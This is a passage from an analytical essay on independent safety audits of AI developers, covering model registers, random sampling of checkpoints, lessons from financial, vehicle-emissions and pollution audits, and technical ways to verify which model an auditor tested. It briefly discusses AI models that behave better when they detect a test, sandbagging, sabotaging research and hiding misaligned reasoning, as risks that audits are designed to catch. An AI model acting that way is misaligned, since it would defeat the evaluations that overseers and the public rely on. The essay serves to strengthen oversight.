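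A redaction statement covers only material that somebody wrote and then removed. Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the sabotage report, and METR did not review whether each answer belonged in the public version. Some of these answers changed METR's assessment. For example, METR downgraded its concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks. METR also learned, and told readers, that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks.

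In a later review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR reported no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but said the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence. A report with no redactions may therefore still depend on non-public evidence that was never in the draft. Auditors should say how much of their conclusion rests on such evidence, as METR did.

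### Reasons for withholding details

Some secrecy helps the public. In a post that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking, and details of techniques that defeat safeguards. Attackers could misuse this information. Published test questions and answers can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well for that reason.

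Developers may have good reason to keep even the existence of an unreleased model secret. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes giving each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", for all internal discussion. Only researchers working on the evaluation can see the model's outputs. Without such precautions, developers would have more reason to withhold early versions from auditors.

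These are strong reasons to withhold test questions and attack methods, but weak reasons to hide which checkpoint the auditor tested, for how long, and with which safeguards. If a developer worries that dated checkpoints would show competitors how long each stage of training took, it could use arbitrary labels and describe only the changes that matter for the test. For example, Ashdown could say that checkpoint 10 had more refusal training than checkpoint 8 without revealing its training methods.

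Timing is a more practical difficulty, because an auditor may finish its summary before the final model exists and so can't say how that model differs from the version tested. The developer knows the differences by the release date and can add a sentence about them to the system card. If its staff are too busy to arrange a retest, they can at least state that nobody retested the final model.

### Models that no report mentions

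Good disclosure lets readers, for example, give less weight to three days of tests than to four weeks, or ignore refusal rates from a checkpoint that later had more refusal training. It also gives developers a reason to offer auditors better access, since the next system card will show how much access they had.

But an auditor can't disclose anything about a model it has never heard of. Ashdown's auditor could truthfully supply every detail on the list above without mentioning the internal coding model, because it never asked for that model and Ashdown had nothing to redact.

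A written statement from the developer can narrow this gap. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Ashdown could similarly state that none of its other models, released or internal, did markedly worse on the auditor's tests, or admit that it had not run the tests on them. Readers would still depend on Ashdown's honesty, but Ashdown would have to lie in writing to hide the coding model's failures, rather than just not mention them.

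## Letting the auditor choose the sample

A developer's written assurance about its other models is only as reliable as the developer. An auditor who knows which models exist can rely less on this assurance by choosing which ones to test. People who audit company accounts, test cars and measure factory pollution have faced the same problem. Their methods suggest a procedure for AI, though none transfers perfectly.

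### The procedure, step by step

1. The developer keeps a model register and gives the auditor a dated copy.
2. The auditor looks for missing models by comparing the register with other records, such as computing use and deployment logs.
3. The auditor picks some entries by risk and draws others at random.
4. Changes on an agreed list trigger a new test.
5. After release, the auditor repeats some tests through an ordinary customer account.

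Ashdown's register would have twelve entries: the ten checkpoints of its public model and the two internal-only models. Each entry would give the date, the checkpoint it came from, the computing power used to train it, who uses it, and its tools, permissions and safeguards. Real registers would be longer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers also have preview versions for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and copies of the weights that run in a customer's own data centre. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that finds the main product well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere.

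Training software may save thousands of model copies that nobody ever uses, so the register needs a rule for which copies to include. Ashdown could list the checkpoint at the end of each stage of training, plus any version that someone outside the training team has used. It should hand over the register before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, it could remove an awkward entry after learning what the auditor picked.

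Suppose Ashdown's chips ran for 100 million hours last year. Serving customers and staff took 40 million of those hours, and the training runs in the register took 50 million. Ashdown has to explain the other 10 million, which could be failed experiments or a model missing from the register. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and warn that it is technically hard to do well. The method also detects large models more easily than small ones. If Ashdown had made its coding model by giving the public model an extra 200,000 hours of training, those hours would be too few to stand out from the experiments.

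Deployment logs are better for finding small models, because they record which model handled each task. The auditor can pick log entries at random and look up each model in the register. With 300 entries, there is a 95% chance of finding an unregistered model that handles 1% of Ashdown's tasks, but only a 26% chance if it handles 0.1%. The auditor needs only the model's identifier and the time, so Ashdown can leave out what users typed.

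The list of triggers should include changes that look minor, such as sending some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which the auditor lists the conditions a finding depends on, and the finding is flagged or downgraded when one changes. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count. Ashdown's auditor could start with new tools, loosened filters, the first use of an internal model outside its own team, and record benchmark scores, which UK AISI suggested as a trigger.

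Last, the auditor opens an account under a name Ashdown won't recognise and reruns some of the tests. If the product refuses far fewer harmful requests than the supplied version did, the auditor knows something has changed. This check works only on the public product with its filters on. Ashdown might also suspend the account for asking about weapons, so the contract should protect such accounts without identifying them.

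### What two draws from twelve would catch

If the auditor can test only two of the twelve entries and draws them at random, each entry has a one in six chance of selection. The table gives the chance that the draw includes at least one faulty entry, with a draw of five for comparison.

| Faulty entries among the twelve | Draw of two | Draw of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 42% |
| 2 | 32% | 68% |
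| 3 | 45% | 84% |
| 6 | 77% | 99% |

Drawing two entries would therefore probably catch a fault that half the entries share, such as one that entered early in training and survived. It would probably miss a fault confined to the two internal-only models, since 68% of possible pairs include neither. Even if the pair includes a faulty model, testing may not reveal the fault. If the internal-only models do something harmful in 1% of tasks, a test of 100 tasks has a 63% chance of showing it at least once, so the overall chance of catching the fault is about 20%.

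That is still better than the zero chance the auditor has if Ashdown offers only its public model. If the auditor makes a fresh draw of two every quarter, the chance of including an internal-only model at least once in a year rises to 78%.

A purely random draw is still a poor plan for Ashdown, because nine of the twelve entries are old checkpoints that nobody uses. The auditor should always test the three models in use (checkpoint 10 and the two internal-only models), then draw two of the nine older checkpoints at random. Testing the older checkpoints would show how behaviour changed during training and whether checkpoint 10 is typical of what Ashdown's methods produce.

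The random part of the sample is worth keeping even when the auditor has good information about risk. Most of that information comes from Ashdown, which may be wrong about which checkpoints are harmless. An auditor who picked only by risk would also be predictable, so Ashdown could prepare the entries it expected the auditor to choose.

### How financial auditors do it

Financial auditors routinely judge thousands of transactions from a sample. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard *AS 2315* requires a sample that the auditor can expect to represent the whole, so every item should have a chance of being selected. Before sampling, the auditor sets aside the items that are too important to risk missing and examines all of them. Ashdown's auditor would do the same with the three models in use.

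The standard also covers incomplete lists. An auditor who samples recorded sales can't find sales that the company left out of its books, and should start from a source that includes the missing items, such as shipping documents. Picking entries from Ashdown's deployment logs and looking for them in the register follows the same logic. PCAOB's *AS 1105* also requires auditors who use information from the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them.

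Sometimes an auditor can't examine an item in the sample, perhaps because documents are missing. The auditor then asks whether the conclusion would change if the item were wrong. If it would, the auditor should consider other ways to get the evidence and whether the reason for the gap casts doubt on management's integrity. If Ashdown refused to supply its coding model, the auditor would assume for the moment that the model fails the test. That assumption would contradict a conclusion that all of Ashdown's models are safe, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as records of the model's past work.

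If the auditor can't get enough evidence, PCAOB's *AS 3105* allows either a qualified opinion, which states an exception, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. The choice depends on how much the missing evidence could matter, but when the client itself imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim. An older British and Irish rule in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* also required the auditor to ask management to lift any restriction serious enough to lead to a disclaimer.

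The exception in a qualified opinion must refer to the possible effects of the missing evidence, not just to the limit on the audit. Ashdown's auditor should therefore write "except for any harmful behaviour we might have found in the internal coding model" rather than "except for the limits on our access", so that readers know what could be wrong. The auditor must also explain the limit in its own report instead of leaving this to the company.

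A narrow audit is acceptable if its title accurately describes what was audited. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor hired to report only on a balance sheet, with full access to the information behind it, faces no limitation and can give a clean opinion on it. Similarly, an auditor hired to test checkpoint 10 can give a clean opinion on checkpoint 10. That opinion becomes misleading when Ashdown presents it as an audit of its AI in general.

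Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite AS 3105 in support. But that standard requires auditors to stop vouching for what they can't check, rather than to conclude that the company is hiding a fault. This milder rule suits AI better for now, because developers sometimes have good security reasons to refuse.

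Auditing models differs from auditing accounts in three ways. An auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in one-twentieth of the items can estimate $60,000 for the whole, but a fault in one checkpoint can't be extrapolated this way, because models are few and differ from one another. Financial auditors can ask a company's customers directly whether they owe the money recorded in its books. Ashdown keeps its own logs and computing records, so an auditor can check them with an outsider only if Ashdown rents its chips from a cloud company that can confirm the hours. A disclaimer is also much more serious for a company that needs audited accounts to sell its shares than for a developer whose audit is voluntary.

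### Cars before and after Volkswagen

Before the Volkswagen scandal, European regulators approved a new type of car based on tests of a few examples that the manufacturer supplied, often before mass production began. The manufacturer also chose and paid the testing service, and could prepare an unusually clean and efficient car, which critics called a "golden vehicle". The approval then covered every car of that type.

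In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the excess emissions by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

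The EU changed both how cars are tested and how they are chosen. It added on-road emissions tests in 2017. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on the market, with at least one check a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the country. The European Commission can test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

Choosing cars at random would not have been enough to catch Volkswagen. Every affected car had the software, so an inspector could have bought one from any dealer and still measured low emissions in the laboratory. Inspectors can avoid the golden vehicle by checking cars in use, and can use road tests to catch a car that detects laboratory testing. AI auditors face both problems, since a fairly chosen model may also behave better when it detects a test. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments where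 the developer can't watch or influence the tests, and note that regulators already use them for car emissions.

Inspectors can buy or borrow a car without asking its maker, and the car stays much the same between tests. An AI auditor can also use a customer account without asking Ashdown, but Ashdown could change the model overnight or send questions from a customer it finds suspicious to a different version. Nobody outside Ashdown can buy access to its internal-only models, so for those the auditor depends on the register.

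### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence about auditors' independence comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test different rules. They took all 473 factories that had to be audited in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half under the new rules for two years. The others went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

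Under the new rules, Duflo and colleagues assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would have cost for most of them. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

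The old system was largely corrupt. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but independent back-checks found readings above the limit at 59% of factories. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of factories, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

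Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme. Average pollution at factories under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories, mostly because the dirtiest factories in the new scheme cleaned up.

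The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Factories also knew the audit dates in advance and could have run cleaner on those days.

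The main problem in Gujarat was that auditors made up their readings, whereas the worry about AI audits is that an honest auditor gets an unrepresentative model. The back-checks are still relevant because they compared the audit with what the factory did on another day, much as an auditor with a customer account compares the supplied model with the product. AI tests are easier to repeat than pollution readings, which vary from day to day, because Ashdown can keep an exact copy of a checkpoint and a second team could test the same version months later.

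Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI, which has only a handful of capable auditors with different specialities. A lottery might send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks. In its first year, the Gujarat scheme could draw on dozens of audit firms doing similar work. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, so accurate reports had consequences that reports from a voluntary AI audit lack.

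### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an auditor receives. The costs in the table are the paper's own rough estimates, and the last column applies each level to the problem of selection.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Cost | What the auditor could conclude about selection |
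|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions through a programming interface and some documents, usually for weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | The finding holds for the versions supplied, but the developer may have picked them to look good |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | The audited model matches the one in use, and the developer did not cherry-pick the test results the auditor checked; hidden models remain possible |
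| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything, for years | Several million dollars a year | The developer has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams, continuously | Several million dollars a year | Even fairly small hidden runs, and models with their safeguards removed, would come to light |

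Even a careful AAL-1 audit of Ashdown could miss both internal-only models, because at this level the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would see records of computing use and interview staff, so they might well learn about the coding model. But auditors at this level still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The first assumption is much safer if the auditor chose the sample.

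At AAL-3, the auditor could demand any model in the register and would have good evidence that no large one is missing. The small coding model from the earlier example might still fall below the agreed size. The auditor would look for developers falsifying their own logs only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues intend that level for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

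In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic, which included interviews and data on training compute, already had some features of AAL-2.

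The levels mostly concern depth, time and methods, and a developer could grant much of all three while still choosing the versions. Auditors could draw their own samples at the lower levels too. Ashdown could let an AAL-1 auditor draw from its register now, through the same interface it would have used to supply versions it chose itself.

### Objections

A register would be valuable to a spy or a competitor, since it lists models that nobody outside the company has heard of. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including stolen passwords, accidental exposure, and access that continues after the test. Companies considering a merger already limit such risks by letting a small "clean team" read secret documents that their other staff can't see. An auditor could read Ashdown's register in the same way, on Ashdown's premises, and draw the sample by entry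 number, so that the testers never learn what the other entries are.

This arrangement protects the register, but not the models. A random draw could select an unfinished model whose theft would be a disaster. If Ashdown refuses to let the auditor query it even remotely because it thinks that is too dangerous, the auditor can record the refusal and qualify the opinion.

The number of checkpoints and the speed of development are harder problems. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) rank audits of models as more expensive, quicker to go out of date and more disruptive to releases than audits of a company's systems or governance. They warn that auditing models may not be feasible when the models change rapidly before release. They also cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. In that time, one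 team could run three consecutive tests of 20 business days each, which would cover Ashdown's three models in use but leave too little time to test any from the random draw.

A large number of checkpoints justifies testing only a sample, but it doesn't justify letting Ashdown choose that sample. The auditor can also vary the depth of its tests, for example by running a one-day test on each checkpoint it draws at random and saving the 20-day tests for the models in use and any checkpoint with a surprising result. Gomez and colleagues note that many developers already have the infrastructure for outside tests, which lowers the extra cost.

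Ashdown's internal auditors, who would report to its board, could keep the register up to date and compare it with the logs every week. The outside auditor could then test whether they do this properly, as financial auditors may do with a company's controls. This would save money, but the outside auditor should still pick some log entries itself, because Ashdown's employees may be reluctant to report a model that their managers left out.

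The shortage of auditors has no quick solution. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for particular tests, and that people who recently left a developer work on narrow technical tasks instead of leading an audit. Both would help with the longer tests and the completeness checks, which need extra staff. Letting the auditor draw the sample doesn't add to the shortage, since testing two models that the auditor picked takes no more people than testing two that Ashdown picked.

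## Checking that the supplied model is the stated one

Drawing a fair sample helps only if the developer then supplies the model that the auditor drew. An auditor who queries a model over the internet sees text, and can't tell from one answer which file of weights produced it. There are three separate claims to check:

1. The auditor tested model X.
2. The public uses model X.
3. X is the model that matters for the audit's conclusion.

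Suppose X is Ashdown's checkpoint 10. The first claim is false if an engineer connects the auditor to checkpoint 9 by mistake, and the second becomes false if Ashdown updates its chat assistant the week after the audit. Even if both are true, the third is false if the internal coding model is the dangerous one.

| Method | The auditor tested X | The public uses X | X is the model that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
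| Written assurance | On the developer's word | On the developer's word | On the developer's word |
| Hash of the weights | If the auditor can hash the file that answered its questions | If the auditor can hash the file that serves customers | No |
| Comparison of outputs | Only with a trusted copy of X to compare | Shows whether the public service differs from the supplied model | No |
| Statement signed by hardware | For the sessions it covers | For the sessions it covers | No |
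| Zero-knowledge proof | For the answers it covers | For the answers it covers | No |

Safety audits have mostly relied on the method in the first row. METR's list of what OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol includes updated written answers but no hash, signed hardware statement or proof. The studies of the technical methods below describe experiments and checks on companies that resell or host models, not safety audits at a frontier developer.

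### Written assurances

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about things METR had to assume but could not observe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 summarises three of METR's assumptions, with examples of the answers.

METR assumed that training had not given the model a reason to hide information or otherwise make the results misleading. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR also assumed that the model was not much better than its predecessors at sandbagging or sabotaging research. OpenAI said the measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR supposed. METR's last assumption was that its results agreed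 with OpenAI's own evidence. OpenAI said it knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved the model's performance.

METR could check some of this indirectly. It measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, which fitted the existing trend, and an automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. But METR could not see how OpenAI had trained the model or what its researchers knew. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR wrote that the answers increased its confidence that the measurements were not misleading. Three months later, METR published a similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and said it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true.

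The published answers about GPT-5 don't identify the checkpoint METR had or include a promise from OpenAI to release the same one. The full checklist may do so, since Sato confirmed that METR had redacted its specific language. In the later list, an answer about how easily METR could monitor the model's reasoning refers to GPT-5 rather than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is probably left over from the earlier evaluation, but a reader can't be sure which model the assurance covers.

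Still, a written assurance can address the third claim, which no technical check can. OpenAI's statement that it knew of no contradictory evidence covers results that METR had no way to request. Ashdown's auditor should ask for a similar written statement that also names the supplied checkpoint and describes how it differs from the one customers use.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string. Changing a single weight in a model file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string. A developer who hands over a hash therefore commits to one exact set of weights without revealing any of them.

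Ashdown could give its auditor the hash of checkpoint 10 before testing starts. If a dispute arises a year later, the auditor can ask to hash the archived file on Ashdown's premises and check whether the two hashes match. Hashing is quick, taking about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte per second.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about the model. A hash is such an identifier, and Ashdown can't later reassign it to a different file, as it could an ordinary label.

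But a file's hash doesn't show that the file produced a given answer. Somebody the auditor trusts has to compute the hash on the machine that answered the auditor's questions, and again on the machines that serve the public. An embedded evaluator could do this, but an auditor who only sends prompts could not. Any change to the file also changes its hash. Developers often convert weights to a less precise number format to save computing power, and the converted file has a different hash even if the model behaves almost identically. Ashdown would have to record every converted copy and explain where it came from.

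### Comparing outputs

An auditor without access to the weights can still test whether two services behave like the same model. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model often answers the same question differently. The auditor therefore collects many answers from each service, rather than one, and compares the two sets.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this check as a hypothesis test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service under test does. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. The auditor samples answers from both, measures how much the two samples differ, and calculates the probability of a difference at least that large if P and Q were equal. If this probability is small, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

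Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. To calculate the distance, they add the average similarity of two answers from the reference to the average similarity of two answers from the service, then subtract twice the average similarity of one answer from each. If the reference and the service are the same, the result should be near zero.

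Suppose the auditor asks the supplied model and Ashdown's public assistant to finish a sentence with one word, ten times each. The supplied model writes "river" nine times and "road" once, while the assistant writes "river" three times and "road" seven times. Among all possible pairs of answers, 80% match when both come from the supplied model, 53% when both come from the assistant, and 34% when one comes from each. The distance is 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34, or about 0.65.

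To see whether 0.65 is large, the auditor pools all twenty answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the distance. Only about 2% of the possible splits give a distance of 0.65 or more. At the usual 5% threshold, the auditor would conclude that the services differ. If the services were the same, the test would still wrongly find a difference up to 5% of the time.

Real tests use longer answers and more prompts. With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer, Gao and colleagues detected altered models with a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The alterations included less precise weights and hidden watermarks. The test also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps. This matters for safety audits, where any difference between the supplied and stated models is likely to be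 further training.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. The results describe the services only as they were then, and a difference did not prove dishonesty, since a faulty setting could also cause one. One author had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.

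Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got weaker results with the same kind of test, which detected a switch to less precise weights in smaller models less than 20% of the time. Asking a model to identify itself worked even less well. It might name its family or maker, but questions about its size or number format got reliable answers less than 5% of the time, so an auditor could not use them to tell checkpoint 9 from checkpoint 10.

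Later tests deal with two complications. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, which changes its answers, and a service may send only some requests to another model, perhaps because its servers are busy. The preprint *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for both. The auditor runs its own copy of the stated model and calculates how surprising each answer is to it. A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Each answer's score is

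z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

Differences in settings tend to move all the scores together. The auditor therefore first adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores centre on zero, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. If scores from the stated model followed a normal distribution, only about 0.3 answers in 200 would score that high. The actual cut-off is higher because it comes from trial runs of the stated model with many ordinary settings.

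On 26 services that showed no sign of substitution, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When one answer in ten came from another model, testing with 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in usage charges and took two to eight minutes on one processor. The stated models had 27 billion and 31 billion parameters. Adapted versions of older tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, detected no substitution in the main comparison once they were set to allow for the same variation that occurs without substitution.

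The exceptions matter most for a safety audit. When 10% of the answers came from the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the test never detected the substitution under ordinary user settings, even with 400 requests. When that release came from another provider, the test detected it 69% of the time with 200 requests. Neighbouring checkpoints are probably at least as similar as successive releases, so finding no substitution would be weak evidence that every customer gets checkpoint 10 rather than checkpoint 9.

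*API-TAIL*'s method also requires the stated model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one, using only questions and answers. It found 7 of 28 services on six platforms inconsistent with the official version, mostly those selling expensive proprietary models. But this method uses the official service as the reference, so it can't show whether the developer's own service runs the stated model.

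A safety auditor can use the version it was given as a reference for checking the public one. After release, Ashdown's auditor could send the same harmless questions to the supplied checkpoint and, through an ordinary account, to the public assistant. Both need the same system prompt and settings, or the test will detect differences in configuration rather than in weights. If the auditor runs a test each month that has a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes, so it should repeat a failed test with new questions before accusing anyone.

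### Replaying answers

An auditor who can run the stated weights can use much stronger evidence. Much of the variation in a model's answers comes from random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. An auditor who also knows the seed can recalculate nearly every choice the stated model should have made.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The auditor recreates the noise from the seed and measures how far the total for the service's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the auditor's highest totals are 5.2 for "river" and 5.1 for "road". If the service wrote "road", the gap is 0.1, which could be a rounding difference between two types of chip. If it wrote a word with a total of 1.0,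 the gap is 4.2, which rounding would not explain. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens.

When the service was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated the correct model from a copy with much less precise weights. A randomly chosen batch from the copy would have a larger gap than one from the correct model more than 99.9% of the time. A second method, which compares compressed records of the model's internal activity, needed only two tokens. The experiments used models such as Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 30 billion). Small changes to the temperature were harder to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B when honest services used different types of chip.

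Replaying the answers of larger models should not take too much computing for auditors. The developer does no extra computing, and the auditor needs to check only a sample. Processing a finished answer is also typically three to five times faster than generating one. For closed models, the obstacle is access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many proposed checks depend on internal records or cooperation that hosted services don't offer, and instead uses the reasoning summaries that customers can see.

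Ashdown could solve this by letting an embedded evaluator replay answers on Ashdown's premises, so that the weights stay there. The evaluator would hash checkpoint 10, run it on a machine the evaluator controls, and compare its output with answers that colleagues had collected from the public assistant. If they matched, the auditor would have good evidence for both of the first two claims.

Ashdown has a reason to want this too. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The weights were correct, and the fault was in how Anthropic's software chose tokens. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout, but a replay could have revealed the problem.

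### Statements signed by hardware

Some chips can produce signed evidence of what they run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When Ashdown loads its software and weights into the protected area, the chip hashes them and signs the hash with that key. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with the one Ashdown committed to earlier. The auditor can also send a new random number for the chip to include in what it signs, which shows that the signature was made after the request.

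Unlike a plain hash, this statement covers the weights on the machine that is answering questions. The auditor could ask for one statement at the start of its tests and others from the public service after release. It would still have to trust the chip's maker and confirm that the signed software uses those weights for every answer. If Ashdown's filter or system prompt runs on another machine, the statement doesn't cover it.

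*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing a performance loss of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chip. Replacing equipment may be the bigger expense. The paper notes that only certain Nvidia processors support the feature, and that companies using chips such as Google's TPUs would have to redesign their systems at considerable cost. A signature either verifies or doesn't, so the method has no statistical error rate, unlike output comparisons, but a flaw in the chip could undermine every statement it signs.

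Ashdown could offer this to an auditor without converting its whole business. A few suitable machines would be enough for the supplied checkpoint, and would establish the first claim. To establish the second claim, Ashdown would need such machines, or something equivalent, throughout its public service.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip's maker. Ashdown would prove that it has weights with the published hash and that running them on a given question produces a given answer. The auditor could check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

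The software turns the model's calculations into equations between polynomials, expressions such as x² + 3x + 1. If a calculation is wrong, at least one pair of polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 values of x, so an auditor who compares them at one value picked at random from a trillion trillion will almost certainly catch the error. The developer commits to the polynomials before it learns the value, and mixes in random numbers so that its replies don't reveal the weights.

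Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take 61 days. A 2024 system took 803 seconds to prove each step of a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to generate commitments, or about six weeks for the same answer. Many such systems also require the model to use only whole numbers, which today's chips handle inefficiently.

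Guo and colleagues make proofs more practical by producing fewer of them and making them less exact. The service commits to its model in advance and records its calculations as it answers. The auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer and later asks for proofs of only those answers. Each proof measures how far the service's calculations were from an ideal run of the stated model, which allows for rounding differences. The prototype slowed the service by about 1%.

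The number of proofs an auditor needs depends on how often another model answers in place of the stated one. In an example from Guo and colleagues, another model produces 10% of the answers, and the check recognises only 1% of those. The chance that any given answer reveals the substitution is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, so the auditor needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. If another model produced only one answer in 1,000, the auditor would need about 300,000.

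The method assumes that a company substitutes a cheaper model to save money, and does so for at least 10% of requests. This assumption suits a customer checking a bill better than an auditor checking a safety claim, because a developer worried about an audit has other motives and might care about only a few requests. For now, a safety auditor could get similar evidence with much less computing by replaying answers on the developer's premises.

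### What a matching identity leaves open

Hurel and colleagues note that pre-release evaluations typically use development checkpoints, so an auditor working before release should often expect the supplied model to differ from the released one. If Ashdown supplies checkpoint 8 and releases checkpoint 10, every method described here should detect a difference, even though Ashdown has done nothing wrong. The auditor then has to find out whether the difference affects its conclusions, which hashes and proofs cannot show.

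A match does not establish the third claim. Proving that the auditor and every customer have checkpoint 10 provides no evidence about the internal coding model, or about how checkpoint 10 behaves with other tools or instructions.

Identity checks are more useful when the auditor chooses the sample. Ashdown could put a hash beside each entry in its model register before the auditor draws the sample. If the auditor then drew checkpoint 6, it could compare hashes to detect whether Ashdown had supplied a better-behaved version under the same name. But the hashes would not reveal a model missing from the register.

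### Keeping the auditor's tests secret

Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy" problem, in which the developer and the auditor each need information that the other wants to protect. The developer wants to protect its weights and training methods, while the auditor wants to protect its questions and scoring rules. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements neglect the auditor's side.

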